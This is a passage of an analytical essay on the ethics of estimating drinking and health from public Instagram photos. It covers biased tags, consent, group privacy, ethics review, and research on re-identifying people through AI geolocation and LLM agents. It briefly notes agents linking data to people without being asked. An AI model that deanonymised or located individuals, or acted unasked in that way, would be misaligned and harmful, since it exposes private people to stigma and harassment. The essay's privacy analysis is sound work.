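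Crawford and Paglen welcomed the planned removal as a first step but doubted how far "technical de-biasing" would solve the deeper problem (The Art Newspaper, 2019). Other dataset owners have made similar decisions. MIT withdrew its 80 Million Tiny Images collection because of racist and offensive content, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*.

Removing a label from the official version of a dataset doesn't remove it from copies. Crawford and Paglen note that people have downloaded such datasets many times and used them in working systems. It is less certain how far the label "alcoholic" spread through ImageNet, because most researchers used only the 1,000 contest categories, and only three of those were kinds of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

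Yang and colleagues add that "safe" means only that a category's name is not offensive, and that inferring the category from a picture may still be impossible or unethical. Replacing "drunkard" with "person with alcohol use disorder" would be more polite, but a photo would still not show whether the label was true.

### Who is judged wrongly

Even neutral words can be wrong more often for some people than for others. In *Fairness in Proprietary Image Tagging Algorithms*, Kyriakou, Barlas and colleagues (2019) gave six commercial tagging services, including Imagga, 597 portraits of men and women from four racial groups. Everyone wore the same grey T-shirt and posed in the same neutral way, so the services could not base their tags on clothes or surroundings.

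The researchers print the tags for three of the women, one Asian, one Black and one white. Imagga tagged all three "man", "male" and "handsome", and tagged two of them "beard". Another service, Clarifai, tagged the Black woman "athlete" and the white woman "friendly". Kasinidou et al. (2021) report that Clarifai was the only service to use words for character traits, and that it used them more often for men than for women and least often for Asian people.

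Such mistakes could carry over into health estimates. The US threshold for excessive drinking is lower for women, so a woman who averages two drinks a day counts as an excessive drinker, but a system that classifies her as a man would place her within the limit. Similarly, a model that treats the label "athlete" as a sign of exercise would have no real evidence of exercise if the label came from a portrait in a grey T-shirt.

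A model can also use race as a stand-in for health. In the 2016 county study, the ten strongest predictors of inactivity included the shares of African American and Hispanic residents. Those figures came from official statistics, but a photo tag such as "caucasian" could give a model the same information. Kocabey and colleagues raise this concern about their own software. Because obesity is more common among African Americans in the US, a program could learn to give people higher weight estimates because they are Black.

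When Kocabey and colleagues tested this, they found a small bias in the other direction. However, their test data had too few suitable pairs of faces, so they had to include some that the software had seen in training. In a similar test with men and women, the software gave the woman the higher body-mass index in 1,037 of 2,000 pairs, a result they call inconclusive.

A model can be accurate about groups and still lead to unfair treatment of their members. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, 20% of group A and 30% of group B are inactive, and a model has learned only to recognise which group someone belongs to. If it gives each person their group's rate, its estimates for the groups are exactly right. But if an insurer charges more to anyone whose estimated chance of being inactive is above 25%, everyone in group B will pay more, including the 700 who are active, and nobody in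 group A will, including the 200 who are inactive.

According to Scism, New York's regulator warned about this kind of substitution, saying that the unconventional data it had found, including data on how people look in photographs, could amount to "disguised and illegal race-based underwriting". Income can play the same role as race. A model that associates wine glasses in restaurants with heavy drinking will tend to flag people who can afford restaurants and miss those who drink the same amount at home.

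The benefits and harms also depend on who posts. In the survey by Bergman and colleagues, women were more likely than men to have posted anything on Instagram and posted more often, and the same was true of Hispanic participants compared with white participants. A model has more data on people who post a lot, so it is more likely to overlook people who post little. They may then miss out on help the model is used to offer, but also avoid price increases based on its inferences.

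### Harm to groups

Most privacy rules protect identifiable people. Group privacy is the idea that information about a group can harm its members even if it doesn't identify any of them. If an insurer decides from shared photos that people in a town drink too much and raises its prices there, moderate drinkers pay more too, even though the insurer has never seen a photo of them.

Something similar has already happened with other data. According to Mayer Brown, New York's investigation found that life insurers used outside data that included community-wide figures on deaths, addiction and smoking. Such figures could make a non-smoker look like a worse risk because many neighbours smoke. Applying them to one applicant is the ecological fallacy, unless the insurer has evidence that living in the area itself affects the risk.

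For counties, this danger seems no greater with photo estimates than with other public health statistics, at least where the photo estimate is no less accurate than the survey. County drinking rates are already public, so a photo model that reproduces them adds little to what an insurer could already know. Keeping such figures secret would also make it harder to argue for a clinic in a county that needs one.

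This argument is less convincing for small groups that no health survey covers. Anyone who has enough posts could estimate drinking among the regulars of one bar, the students in one dormitory or the members of one sports club. Suppose a model estimates that 45 of a club's 60 members drink heavily. Anyone who believes the estimate will give each member a 75% chance of being a heavy drinker, so membership alone counts against an applicant. The club might be able to show that the estimate is wrong, but only if it learns that the estimate exists.

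## Does posting a photo in public amount to consent?

Some researchers who use people's photos without asking argue that posting in public is a form of consent. Others accept that nobody consented but argue that this kind of work doesn't require consent.

Some people see a public post as consent because the user chose to make it public. Instagram users can make their accounts private, and most adults know that strangers can see a public post. Conway (2014), in *Ethical Issues in Using Twitter for Public Health Surveillance and Research*, collected the ethical arguments from 13 papers. Some authors argued that Twitter users have no reasonable expectation of privacy, or that they are responsible for what they post. Strict protection can also be condescending. Zimmer (2018), a privacy scholar, points out that a rule against ever quoting tweets would ignore the wishes of people who wrote them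 for a public audience.

The argument that consent is unnecessary rests on the effort of asking for it and the low risk to each photo's owner. The 2016 county study used hundreds of thousands of strangers' photos, and contacting every owner would have been a far bigger job than the study itself. A message from a researcher about a county's drinking might also bother people more than the research would. The risk to each owner is low because county totals don't identify anyone.

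Health departments have also long collected data about disease, sometimes with names attached, without asking each patient. *Ethical issues in public health surveillance* (2017), a systematic review, describes consent as arguably the most contested issue in the field. In its 2017 guidelines on surveillance ethics, the World Health Organization argues that because everyone benefits from surveillance, everyone has an obligation to contribute when it requires complete and reliable data and the right protections are in place. In those cases, WHO says, informed consent is not ethically required. If many people opted out of a cancer registry, for example, officials could miss a cluster of cases near a factory.

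This reasoning doesn't transfer well to photos from Instagram. The county study already left out everyone who doesn't post, so its record would have been incomplete even without refusals. WHO also says that data must be good to be used ethically, and the photos predicted excessive drinking only weakly. Whether or not an agency asks for consent, WHO expects it to have oversight, keep the data secure and tell the public about the purpose and risks. WHO lists collecting data that reveal stigmatised behaviour among the changes that may need ethical scrutiny.

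WHO wrote these guidelines mainly for governments and health agencies. A university team or company that measures the same thing doesn't have a health department's authority. WHO expects a research ethics committee or similar body to approve a project before researchers reuse surveillance data. It also opposes giving identifiable data to agencies likely to act against individuals.

A health department would have a better case for monitoring drinking through photos without consent if it announced the program and put it under independent oversight. But WHO has not settled the question of consent for social media data. The 2017 guidelines end with a call for more work on the ethics of big data, and they note that people are probably unaware of many later uses of what their devices record. WHO's *Ethics in public health surveillance* (2024) lists social network data among the newer tools that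 agencies use or are considering, but does not discuss consent for it.

### Public to whom?

The best-known reply to the argument that "the data is already public" is Zimmer's (2010) *But the data is already public*, which examines a set of Facebook profiles that researchers released in 2008. The dataset covered a class of 1,640 first-year students at an American college, which outsiders soon worked out was Harvard. The project's leader said the dataset contained almost nothing that wasn't on Facebook. But Zimmer explains that the research assistants who saved the profiles belonged to the college's Facebook network, and at that time a student could show a profile to the network and hide it from everyone else. The assistants could view 1,446 profiles, some of which had probably been closed to outsiders. The team acknowledged in its documentation that whether a profile was public depended on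 which assistant was looking.

This objection is weaker against the county study, which describes its photos as publicly available, but Zimmer's other objection still applies. When critics raised privacy concerns, the Facebook project's leader asked what hackers might want to do with the data, a question that assumes privacy matters only if someone suffers harm. Zimmer replies that taking personal information from the setting a person chose and putting it in a database for outsiders offends their dignity and takes away their control, even without further harm. The offence seems slight if the researchers keep only county totals, but it is more serious if they keep a record of one person's drinking.

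The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity describes what changes more precisely. It defines privacy as information flowing in ways that fit the legitimate norms of the setting, such as a doctor's office or a school, rather than as secrecy. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes each flow by five features: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is and on what terms it passes. The table applies these features to the restaurant photo. The insurer is hypothetical.

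| | Posting the photo | The county study | An insurer screening applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| About whom | The owner and anyone else in the picture | The same people, then the county | One applicant |
| Sender | The owner | Another research team, which had collected the photos | A data broker |
| Recipient | Followers and other visitors | The researchers and their tagging service | The insurer |
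| Type of information | A meal out | Tags, then a drinking rate | An estimate of the applicant's drinking |
| Terms | Anyone may look, and the owner can delete it | Bulk collection for research, without notice | Used to set a price, without notice |

Nissenbaum gives the example of a video camera in the street. People can normally see who is looking at them in the street, but they can't see who is watching through a camera, even if, as its defenders say, anyone walking past could see the same people. Someone whose photos are downloaded by a program can't see who is looking either.

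Agreeing to show a photo is also not the same as agreeing to reveal what it implies. An estimate of someone's drinking is a different type of information from a picture of a table. Nissenbaum asks whether the norms for the original data are enough to govern what others infer from it. For health inferences, they don't seem to be. Garimella and colleagues tried machine-generated tags partly because these can reveal what an image's owner leaves out, and it is hard to argue that people consented to disclose what they left out.

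Friends and colleagues also draw conclusions from photos, and someone who posts a picture of wine every evening can expect them to notice. Other inferences are harder to foresee. Someone who posts a photo of a newly painted kitchen may not have noticed the box of test strips on the worktop, and people who posted photos ten years ago could not have known what software would later infer from them.

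Contextual integrity doesn't always favour asking for consent. Nissenbaum criticises the "notice and choice" approach, which treats any practice as acceptable if people were told about it and could refuse. On her view, using tag totals to plan alcohol services could be appropriate without consent, and selling drinking estimates to insurers could be wrong even if users had ticked a consent box. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* calls the theory a dominant one, perhaps the dominant one, among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science. The theory is weak here because there is no settled norm for machines that read public photos. If platforms do this routinely, people may come to expect it without having had a say. Nissenbaum requires norms to be legitimate as well as common, but people will disagree about which norms are legitimate.

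### Two designs

The county study's paper mentions neither consent nor an ethics review. Even someone who knew about the project that first gathered the photos would not have known about this study. Because people did not know, the researchers got photos from some who would have refused to take part, and nobody changed what they posted because of the study. But the researchers could not ask anyone what was in the glass or how much they drank, so they could test their estimates only against county statistics.

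In the Dartmouth study of individual accounts, participants agreed to an online consent form before the survey and afterwards gave separate permission for an app to read their Instagram posts. They could stop at either step. The university's ethics board approved the study, and Hassanpour and colleagues stored the posts on a secure server under a code instead of a name. Unlike the county study, this design included each person's own report of their drinking.

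Asking for consent probably made the sample less representative, since people with something to hide may have been the least willing to join. Refusals can be common, as they were in the Instagram study of depression.

The Dartmouth team asked for consent and still collected more than twice as many photos as Garimella and colleagues tagged, but the photos came from too few people to describe drinking county by county. Spread evenly over 100 counties, the participants with posts would come to about 23 per county. Even 100 people per county would have required 10,000 participants. Consent is therefore a serious obstacle to estimating rates for many small areas, but much less of one to testing whether photos reveal a person's habits.

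Consent matters more when a study produces an estimate about each participant. Garimella and colleagues suggest that machine-generated tags could help design interfaces that identify users who need support. Such a tool would single people out, so its designers couldn't argue that the results are only totals. They would need something closer to the Dartmouth procedure.

### When the owner deletes a photo

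When Garimella and colleagues sent their 200,000 sampled images for tagging, 10,707 (5.4%) were no longer public. The owners had deleted them or changed their privacy settings, or Instagram had suspended the accounts. These photos dropped out of the machine-tagged data because the tagging service needed the image itself.

The researchers already had the hashtags as text, so they didn't need to retrieve the photos, and the paper mentions no check on whether the photos in the hashtag sample were still public. If those photos disappeared at the same rate as the ones the researchers tried to retrieve, the hashtag results draw on roughly 10,700 photos that their owners or Instagram had taken down.

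The team also put its machine-generated tags online for anyone to download. If the owner of a restaurant photo deleted it a week later, the tag "glass" would remain in every copy of the tag file.

When an owner withdraws a photo, researchers should delete any list of tags attached to that photo or account, because it still describes what the owner withdrew. But removing one photo barely changes a county total. If 300 of 2,000 photos show a glass, removing one of those 300 lowers the share from 15.00% to 14.96%. Refitting a model for a change that small would be pointless, though researchers could leave the photo out when they next update the model.

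A workable policy would be to check all the photos again just before the analysis, drop any that are no longer online, announce a final date for withdrawal and publish only totals. Researchers often can't tell a deliberate deletion from a suspended account, so it is safer to treat both as withdrawals. Checking requires a link to each photo, which can identify the owner, so the researchers would have to store the links separately and destroy them after the final date.

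Respecting deletions can also distort the results, since people probably delete embarrassing photos more often than other photos. Suppose 15% of the 200,000 photos showed a glass, but half of the 10,707 missing ones did. The share among the remaining photos would be 13.0%. This would matter little if it happened equally everywhere, but it would bias the comparison between counties if people in some deleted such photos more often than people in others. WHO has a similar concern about opt-outs from surveillance. But the study already misses everyone who doesn't post, so this distortion is a weak reason to keep using photos that people have taken down.

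Chiauzzi and Wicks (2019) warn in *Digital Trespass* that consent given once may not reflect a participant's later willingness to share. Someone who joined a study as a student may feel differently about it when applying for jobs.

### People in the background, and children

The people at the next table in a restaurant photo didn't post it. They can't make it private or delete it, and they may not know it exists, so the argument that posting is consent doesn't apply to them. Researchers can only argue that they don't need these people's consent. That is reasonable if the photo just adds one to a county's count of photos labeled "glass", but not if someone asks a chatbot how much the man in the background drinks.

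The Dartmouth study had a consent form, but it also used data from people who had not signed it. Besides participants' own posts, the team collected 475,000 comments, many of them by other people. The researchers also found that people at higher risk tended to have more faces in their photos. One person's consent thus let the researchers use the words and faces of that person's friends. Leaving out other people's comments would have avoided part of this problem, but the model relied on them heavily.

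Children raise further difficulties. The Dartmouth survey was open only to people aged 18 or over. The county study describes no age limit, so it may well include photos that teenagers posted and photos that parents posted of their children. A parent can decide to show a child's picture to friends, but the child may later object to what software infers from it.

Researchers who study children normally need a parent's permission, but in a study of teenage drinking, asking the parents could reveal the behaviour that the teenager was hiding from them. Using the photos without asking anyone is not obviously better, because the behaviour is illegal and the teenager may not understand who can see a post. Researchers who want to exclude children might have to estimate ages from faces, as the Rochester team did, which is itself a sensitive inference. Age estimates are often wrong, so some children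 would remain in the data.

### What users expect

People tend to accept health research on their posts, with conditions. In a UK study, *Understanding Public Attitudes Toward Researchers Using Social Media*, Golder, Scantlebury and Christmas (2019) asked 47 people about researchers searching social media posts for side effects of medicines. They interviewed 24 people, held a focus group with three and discussed the subject with 20 on patient forums. Most participants were in favour, largely because they saw a benefit to others, but their support depended on the platform and on whether the research might harm vulnerable people. Participants disagreed about whether researchers should ask for consent, which they regarded as difficult to obtain.

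Four of the 47 participants opposed any use of social media data for research. Three were among the 20 forum users, and one was among the 27 people whom the researchers met in person. These numbers are tiny, but forum users are the people whose posts such research is most likely to use. One focus group member could imagine discussing the side effects of chemotherapy in a closed support group but not in an open forum, so the audience mattered to her.

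These answers are weak evidence about photos. Someone who writes that a medicine caused a rash has chosen to disclose the rash. The participants were not asked about software that infers a drinking problem from photos of dinner, and they might have been less accepting of it.

For *Through Their Eyes*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people in China, many of them students, about what vision-language models can infer from videos they post. Fourteen talked about the models' ability to infer places and activities, and 13 about age and gender. Participants could expect an inference and still be uncomfortable with it. Eight feared that someone could use the models to identify or harass them, and five described shock, fear or a sense of violation. One participant was "dumbfounded" when a model named the street from a photo of a pigeon.

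Some participants also had doubtful ideas about how the models work. One suspected that a model could read a whole photo album after receiving a single picture, and another that it combined videos from several platforms. If users don't know what a model can see, their decision to post is hardly informed consent to its inferences. Much like those in the British study, the participants were more willing to disclose things when they got a clear benefit and some control. Seventeen interviews can show which concerns exist but not how common they are. The Priva-See experiment provides similar evidence from a larger sample, in which people became less willing to share their camera roll after seeing an AI's guesses about them.

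Chiauzzi and Wicks describe an actual case from 2009, when the company Nielsen used an unauthorised account to copy about 5% of the discussions in a mood disorder forum on PatientsLikeMe, a website where patients share their experiences. PatientsLikeMe stopped the copying and told all its members, and about 200 closed their accounts. That was probably a small share of the membership, but those members gave up a source of support. The forum was also less public than an open Instagram account, so the case is better evidence about broken trust than about public posts.

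### What the rules and ethics committees require

In the United States, the main rules for research on people, known as the Common Rule, cover federally funded research, and many universities apply them more widely. The rules protect "human subjects", meaning people researchers interact with or obtain identifiable private information about. Information that anyone can look up usually doesn't count as private, so a study that only downloads public photos may fall outside the rules, or an ethics board may exempt it from full review. The leader of the Facebook project gave a similar explanation for Harvard's approval, saying that his team didn't talk to the students but only accessed their information.

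Chiauzzi and Wicks consider relying on the Common Rule in this way inadequate, particularly for stigmatised conditions such as mental illness. The rule's current definition also covers research that "generates" identifiable private information. Unlike a county's drinking rate, an estimate that a named person drinks heavily could arguably count as such information, even if every photo behind it was public, because the person never published that conclusion.

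Few health studies of public posts report a full ethics review. In *Ethical and Methodological Considerations of Twitter Data for Public Health Research*, Takats, Kwan and colleagues (2022) examined 367 papers published up to October 2019. Of these, 119 (32%) reported that an ethics board had reviewed or approved the work, but 68 of those had received an exemption, so at most 51 (14%) reported a full review. Another 23 stated that they didn't need approval. The rest didn't mention approval or were unclear about it, though some of those teams may have had it.

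In one review of Twitter research, none of the studies that used only Twitter data sought consent. Skipping consent is easier to defend when a paper reports only totals than when it prints direct quotations or identifying details, as 62 papers did. Only 21 of those 62 discussed ethics, and 70% of all the papers reviewed discussed neither ethics nor privacy. The review covers Twitter and mostly text, so the figures for photo studies could differ.

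Ethics committees disagree about whether to require consent for research on public posts. *From "a Fair Game" to "a Form of Covert Research"* (Hibbin, Samuel and Derrick, 2018) reports interviews with 19 committee members from 13 of the 63 British universities contacted. Seven regarded public posts as largely "fair game". Many others with little experience of such research wanted researchers to ask for consent every time, as they would offline. At least one member expressed both views. Members agreed more about password-protected sites, where 17 of the 19 thought researchers needed consent.

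The members who had done social media research tended to take a middle position. They accepted that researchers can't ask the people who wrote millions of tweets for consent, and they worried less about large datasets reported only as totals. For smaller or more sensitive projects, they suggested asking a forum's moderator, letting people opt out, or seeking consent afterwards. Several of these options would be hard to use on Instagram, where a photo of a restaurant table has no moderator to ask and the person who posted it can't opt out of a study they haven't heard about.

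## Can people be re-identified from tags, totals or published examples?

Re-identification means linking a study's results back to a person. The link can come from an example printed in a paper, an unusual combination of tags, times and places, a change between two published totals, or a face or background that also appears in another picture. Researchers who use public photos without asking often argue that their results identify nobody, which is true only if nobody can make such a link.

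### Examples printed in papers

*Don't quote me* (Ayers, Caputi and colleagues, 2018) examined 112 population health papers from 2015 and 2016 that used Twitter, 81 of which quoted at least one tweet. By searching for the quoted words, the researchers identified at least one account holder in 68 of those 81 papers. Twenty-three papers printed a username, and only one study reported getting consent to disclose identifying information.

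The researchers counted a paper once they had found one person quoted in it, so the study doesn't show what share of all the quoted people they could have found. Their search also favoured papers that include quotations, because it looked for the words "read", "coded" or "content" in titles and abstracts. The broader review by Takats and colleagues found quotations or identifying details in a much smaller share of papers.

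Printing captions and hashtags word for word carries much the same risk as quoting a tweet. A long list of hashtags in its original order may be as distinctive as a sentence. Some search engines accept a picture as the query, so a published photo may also be traceable. These engines probably cover Instagram less fully than Twitter's search covered tweets, so the figure of 68 in 81 doesn't apply directly to photos. But acquaintances may recognise a face or a kitchen without searching, and a researcher can't paraphrase a photo as easily as a sentence.

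The 2016 county study prints a real user's photo with its hashtags. The study did not estimate that person's drinking, so the example probably does little harm. In a paper about detecting alcohol problems, the same photo would suggest that the user has one.

Ayers and colleagues point out that publication is permanent, so people who later delete a post can't remove it from the paper. They also argue that quotations add no scientific value to studies of whole populations. Their second argument is less convincing for studies of image recognition, where readers need to see a picture to judge whether the tags fit, although the picture doesn't have to come from a stranger's account.

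### Unusual combinations

Details that many people share can single someone out when combined. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites two well-known results. Latanya Sweeney found that postcode, date of birth and gender were enough to single out 87% of the US population. De Montjoye and colleagues (2013) found that four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records.

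Suppose a file lists 10,000 Instagram accounts under code numbers, with the time and place of each post. If 2% of them posted from a certain neighbourhood on a certain Sunday, that leaves 200 accounts. If one in 20 of those also posted from a certain park on Tuesday, ten remain, and a third detail shared by one in 20 leaves one or none. In practice the group would often shrink more slowly, because people who live near each other tend to visit the same places.

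Even when only one record in a file matches, an outsider needs a second source to name the person, such as a colleague's memory of where the person was or a public account in the person's own name. Once the outsider has identified the person, they can link every other post under the same code number to that person, including posts they had never seen.

Most photo collections contain far fewer points per person than phone records, so the 95% figure would be too high for many accounts. Someone who posts every run and every meal is probably easy to single out, but it may be hard to do the same with one photo with a location a year.

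Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) concluded that 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset, even an incomplete one. They used a statistical model to estimate how often a match would be right when a file covers only a sample of the population. Organisations that release such files sometimes argue that a match could be a coincidence, because somebody outside the sample may have the same traits.

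That result assumes the attributes are correct, but traits that a model guesses from photos are sometimes wrong. GPT-4V reached 77.6% accuracy on Reddit images. At that rate, if errors were independent, all 15 guesses would be right for only about 2% of people (0.776¹⁵ = 0.022). An outsider could allow for a few wrong guesses, but would then match more of the wrong people.

### The tag file from the 2016 study

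Garimella and colleagues put their machine-generated tags online, but their paper doesn't list the fields in the file. The original photos came with coordinates, times, hashtags and comments, so the file could include much more than tags. Whether someone could use it to re-identify people depends on what each row contains.

| Contents of each row | What an outsider could do |
|---|---|
| County and tags | Very little, unless the tags are unusual or the outsider has a copy of the photo |
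| Also the time and coordinates | Match the row to a post they already know about |
| Also a code for the account | Find the same person's other photos after one match |
| Also a link to the photo | Go straight to the post, if it is still online |

Even a row with only a county and tags could be distinctive if it included the confidence score for each tag, because two different photos will rarely get the same long list of tags and scores. Someone who has a copy of the photo could therefore use the list to identify its row.

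Since the photos were public when the team had them tagged, a match would often lead to something anyone could already see. A match would matter more if the owner had since deleted the photo, or if the software had attached a tag such as "drunkard". A code for each account would probably add little risk in this study, because the photos were a random sample and many accounts probably contributed only one or two.

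Account codes are more revealing in a dataset that follows the same people over time. *Multilayer Network Datasets* describes a collection of 1.7 million Instagram posts by about 2,000 users, gathered in early 2014. The records replace the names of users and posts with anonymous codes, but keep each post's exact time, tags, and numbers of likes and comments. Each user has about 850 posts on average. Anyone who recognised one post by its time and tags would learn that user's code, and could use it to find the user's other posts in the dataset.

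### A change between two totals

Publishing only totals hides the individual records, but a change in a total can still reveal information about one person. Suppose a website shows how many photos in a collection have the tag "alcohol" in each county, and updates the figures when people delete photos. If a woman deletes three photos and her county's count falls from 41 to 38, all three had the tag, provided nothing else in the collection has changed.

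A colleague who knew about the deletions could work this out without seeing the photos. A count of 39 would instead mean that two of the three had the tag, and 41 would mean that none did. If the website published counts for all 1,750 tags from the 2016 study and she deleted a single photo, the tags whose counts fell by one would be all of that photo's tags.

The colleague has to know how many of her photos were in the collection and that nobody else's were added or removed in the meantime. Otherwise, a drop of three could mean that she deleted two tagged photos and a stranger deleted one. This uncertainty gives real protection in a large collection that is updated infrequently. In the 2016 study, an average of about 107 photos per county had disappeared by the time of tagging, and one person's three would be hard to pick out among that many. Daily updates for a small town would be much riskier.

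The same subtraction can work on two tables published on the same day. If one table shows 41 tagged photos for the county and another shows 38 for the county without a certain village, the village has three. If only one person there posts, all three are theirs. Hiding small counts would not help in either case, because 41 and 38 are well above any usual minimum. Random noise protects better, but only if there is enough to hide a difference of three.

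### Faces, clothes and backgrounds

A photo without a name can still identify someone if it matches another photo that has one. Besides faces, software can compare clothing, belongings and the way people walk in videos, according to *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026). Blurring the face in a party photo therefore gives limited protection if the same person posted a selfie in the same jacket that evening.

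The background of a photo can show where someone took it. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* points out that widely available AI tools can often work out the location even when the owner has removed the GPS data, and that most people don't know this. Their accuracy depends heavily on the picture. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models. The best, GPT-4.1, placed 61% of pictures resembling social media posts within 1 km of their true location, but only 11.6% of street views from around the world within 100 km.

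About 85% of the pictures in the social media set contained readable text, such as shop signs, which probably explains much of the difference. Every model's score on this set is a whole percentage, which suggests the team tested only about 100 pictures. If so, the 61% could easily be off by ten points.

*Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a broader mix of photos. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash located 24.3% of 4,536 Flickr photos to within 1 km, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol located 17.2%. Both figures are lower than GPT-4.1's 61%, but the photos were different, so the gap doesn't show that models have got worse.

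Jiang and colleagues also found that some location tools work partly by matching the photographer rather than the place. These tools compare a new photo with millions of photos whose locations are known. One of them, GeoRanker, placed 32.7% of the Flickr photos within 1 km using its original collection. This fell to 12.1% after the researchers removed all other photos by the same photographers. With a control collection of the same reduced size, also without copies of the test photos, the figure was 25.1%, so the smaller collection and missing copies explain only part of the drop.

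For Flickr photographers with other photos in the collection, a simple matching program's closest match was by the same photographer 23.2% of the time. Matching by distance alone would have given 14.2%. The researchers suggest that cameras and shooting habits leave recognisable traces. Someone who keeps a second, anonymous account and never shows their face on it could therefore still be identified by the look of their photos, although the study tested location tools and didn't try to name anyone.

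Photos of people at home are harder to locate than photos of streets and sights. *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on 500 photos that the researchers took in California, including staged selfies and pictures of private homes. Given three guesses, GPT-5 came within 564 metres of the right spot for 22% of the photos. That distance is the limit for "precise geolocation" in California's privacy law. On average, the models did worse on pictures of homes than on pictures of people in public places, and worst when the only clues were in reflections.

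In a suburb with 3,000 residents per square kilometre, locating a photo to within 564 metres still leaves about 3,000 candidates, because a circle of that radius covers about one square kilometre. The location becomes identifying when combined with other details, such as an approximate age, a dog and a red car, or when a house number is visible.

*Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* reports that OpenAI's o3, using web search and a zoom tool, located a separate set of 50 pictures of people at private homes across the United States with a median error of 1.09 km. But Luo and colleagues took those pictures from Google Street View, so matching views were already online, which would not be the case for a photo taken in a back garden.

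Models don't reliably withhold sensitive locations. Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 leading models in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* and found that they often disclosed more than people considered appropriate.

### Putting the clues together

Most single photos don't contain enough to identify their owner, so re-identification often depends on whether a model can tell that several pictures belong to the same person. *MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 40 invented people. Each had ten images and a written description, with details such as a face, a name, an address or travel plans spread among them. Models had to decide, for example, whether two pictures showed the same person, or link a face to a place and then to an identity.

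Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking had the highest average score, 0.87 out of 1. A version about one-eighth its size did just as well. GPT-5 scored only 0.46, but it refused 45% of the questions, which the researchers counted as failures. When it answered, it was right 91% of the time. It may have refused the harder questions, which would inflate the 91%, but its low overall score clearly doesn't mean it lacks the ability.

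GPT-5's refusals protect people only from users who rely on GPT-5. Anyone can download the Qwen models, which almost never refused. But the test was easier than the task would be in real life, because the models were given the relevant pictures and didn't have to find them among millions. Sun and colleagues also note that real evidence is noisier and less complete.

Lermen and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could find one person among many, using text instead of images. They selected 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, then removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each person's posts. The agent, which could search the web, correctly identified 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person for 25. Each search cost $1 to $4.

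These people were probably easier to find than most, because they hadn't tried to be anonymous. A more realistic test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. As far as the researchers could verify by hand, the agent identified nine of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. But a published research project is an unusually good clue, and most people's posts contain nothing like it.

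People who share more are also easier to re-identify. In another test, the researchers split the posts of Reddit users who discussed films into two sets and tried to match each user across them. At a threshold where 90% of the proposed matches were correct, they matched 3.1% of people who had mentioned only one film in both sets, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten. Photos could add similar clues, such as a recurring bicycle or view from a window, but this study didn't test them.

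The share of people identified fell surprisingly little as the number of candidates grew. When the researchers matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, again with 90% of the proposed matches correct, they identified 68.3% of people among 1,000 candidates and 55.2% among 89,000. An older method, adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, identified almost nobody, though it does much better on the orderly data it was designed for. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), a traditional method identified 56.0% of people from the sparsest Netflix data, compared with 79.2% for AI agents. The agents also sometimes linked data to people without being asked.

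In the LinkedIn test, everyone the researchers looked for had an account among the candidates. Someone trying to identify who runs an anonymous account about recovering from addiction can't be sure that the candidates include the owner. If all 1,000 people searched for have an account among the candidates, a method that finds 55.2% of them with 90% precision makes 552 correct matches and about 61 wrong ones. If only 100 do and the method still makes 61 wrong matches, it makes just 55 correct ones. More than half the people it names would then have no connection to the anonymous accounts, and they might have to explain drinking or an illness that wasn't theirs.

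## Which technical and research safeguards work, and how well?

The earliest chance to prevent an inference is before a photo goes online, when its owner can still edit it or decide not to post it. In *Raising Awareness of Location Information Vulnerabilities in Social Media Photos using LLMs*, Ma, Sarsenbayeva and colleagues (2025) tested an iPhone app that looks for clues to a photo's location. The app marks the text in the photo and uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to identify the place. Users can blur or crop the text or cover it with an emoji, and the app then checks the edited photo again. A landmark such as a famous bridge is hard to cover, so when the app recognises one, it advises users to post the photo only after they have left the area.

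Over two weeks, 19 people used the app to check 682 photos, and it flagged 54.7% of them as possibly revealing a location. The true share of such photos is probably lower, because about half of the flagged photos contained only text, and the app seems to have flagged any readable words, even words unrelated to a place.

In interviews afterwards, ten participants said they meant to change how they take or share photos, such as by pointing the camera away from street signs. Ma and colleagues didn't track what anyone posted, so we don't know whether they did. Three participants felt more comfortable sharing photos because the app had checked them. That confidence could be misplaced, because the app would mark the name on a restaurant's menu but not the four glasses on the table.

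An app that also looked for signs of illness or drinking would have to warn people more often. One participant said that frequent warnings can become "numbing", and gave warnings about the layout of a home's interior as an example of low-risk ones to ignore. Yet a box of test strips on a kitchen worktop would appear in a photo of a home's interior. Automatic checks may also give needless warnings. *On the Robustness of Vision-Language Models in Zero-shot Privacy Classification* (2025) tested models that sort photos into private and public, and found that compression and noise mostly made them mistake public photos for private ones.

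People readily recognize that medicine is private once they see it in a picture. Akcay, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *More than Meets the Eye*, asked 92 people how comfortable they would be sharing various AI-generated pictures set in a café or an office. On a scale from 1 to 5, average comfort with sharing a face was 3.13. It fell to 1.65 with medicine in the background, but only to 2.99 with a tattoo and 2.96 with a landmark, and neither of the last two drops was statistically significant. When medicine appeared with another object, participants' ratings followed the medicine in about two-thirds of cases. Tattoos and landmarks can help identify someone, so people probably underestimate the privacy risk they pose.

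Akcay and colleagues recommend that privacy tools give priority to objects such as medicine, which dominate people's judgements. This makes sense when the owner hasn't noticed the medicine, but if it is in plain view, a warning about the landmark would be more informative. The study included no drinks, so it can't show whether people regard a wine glass as sensitive. It also measured opinions about invented pictures and did not test a tool.

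### Changing the image so that models misread it

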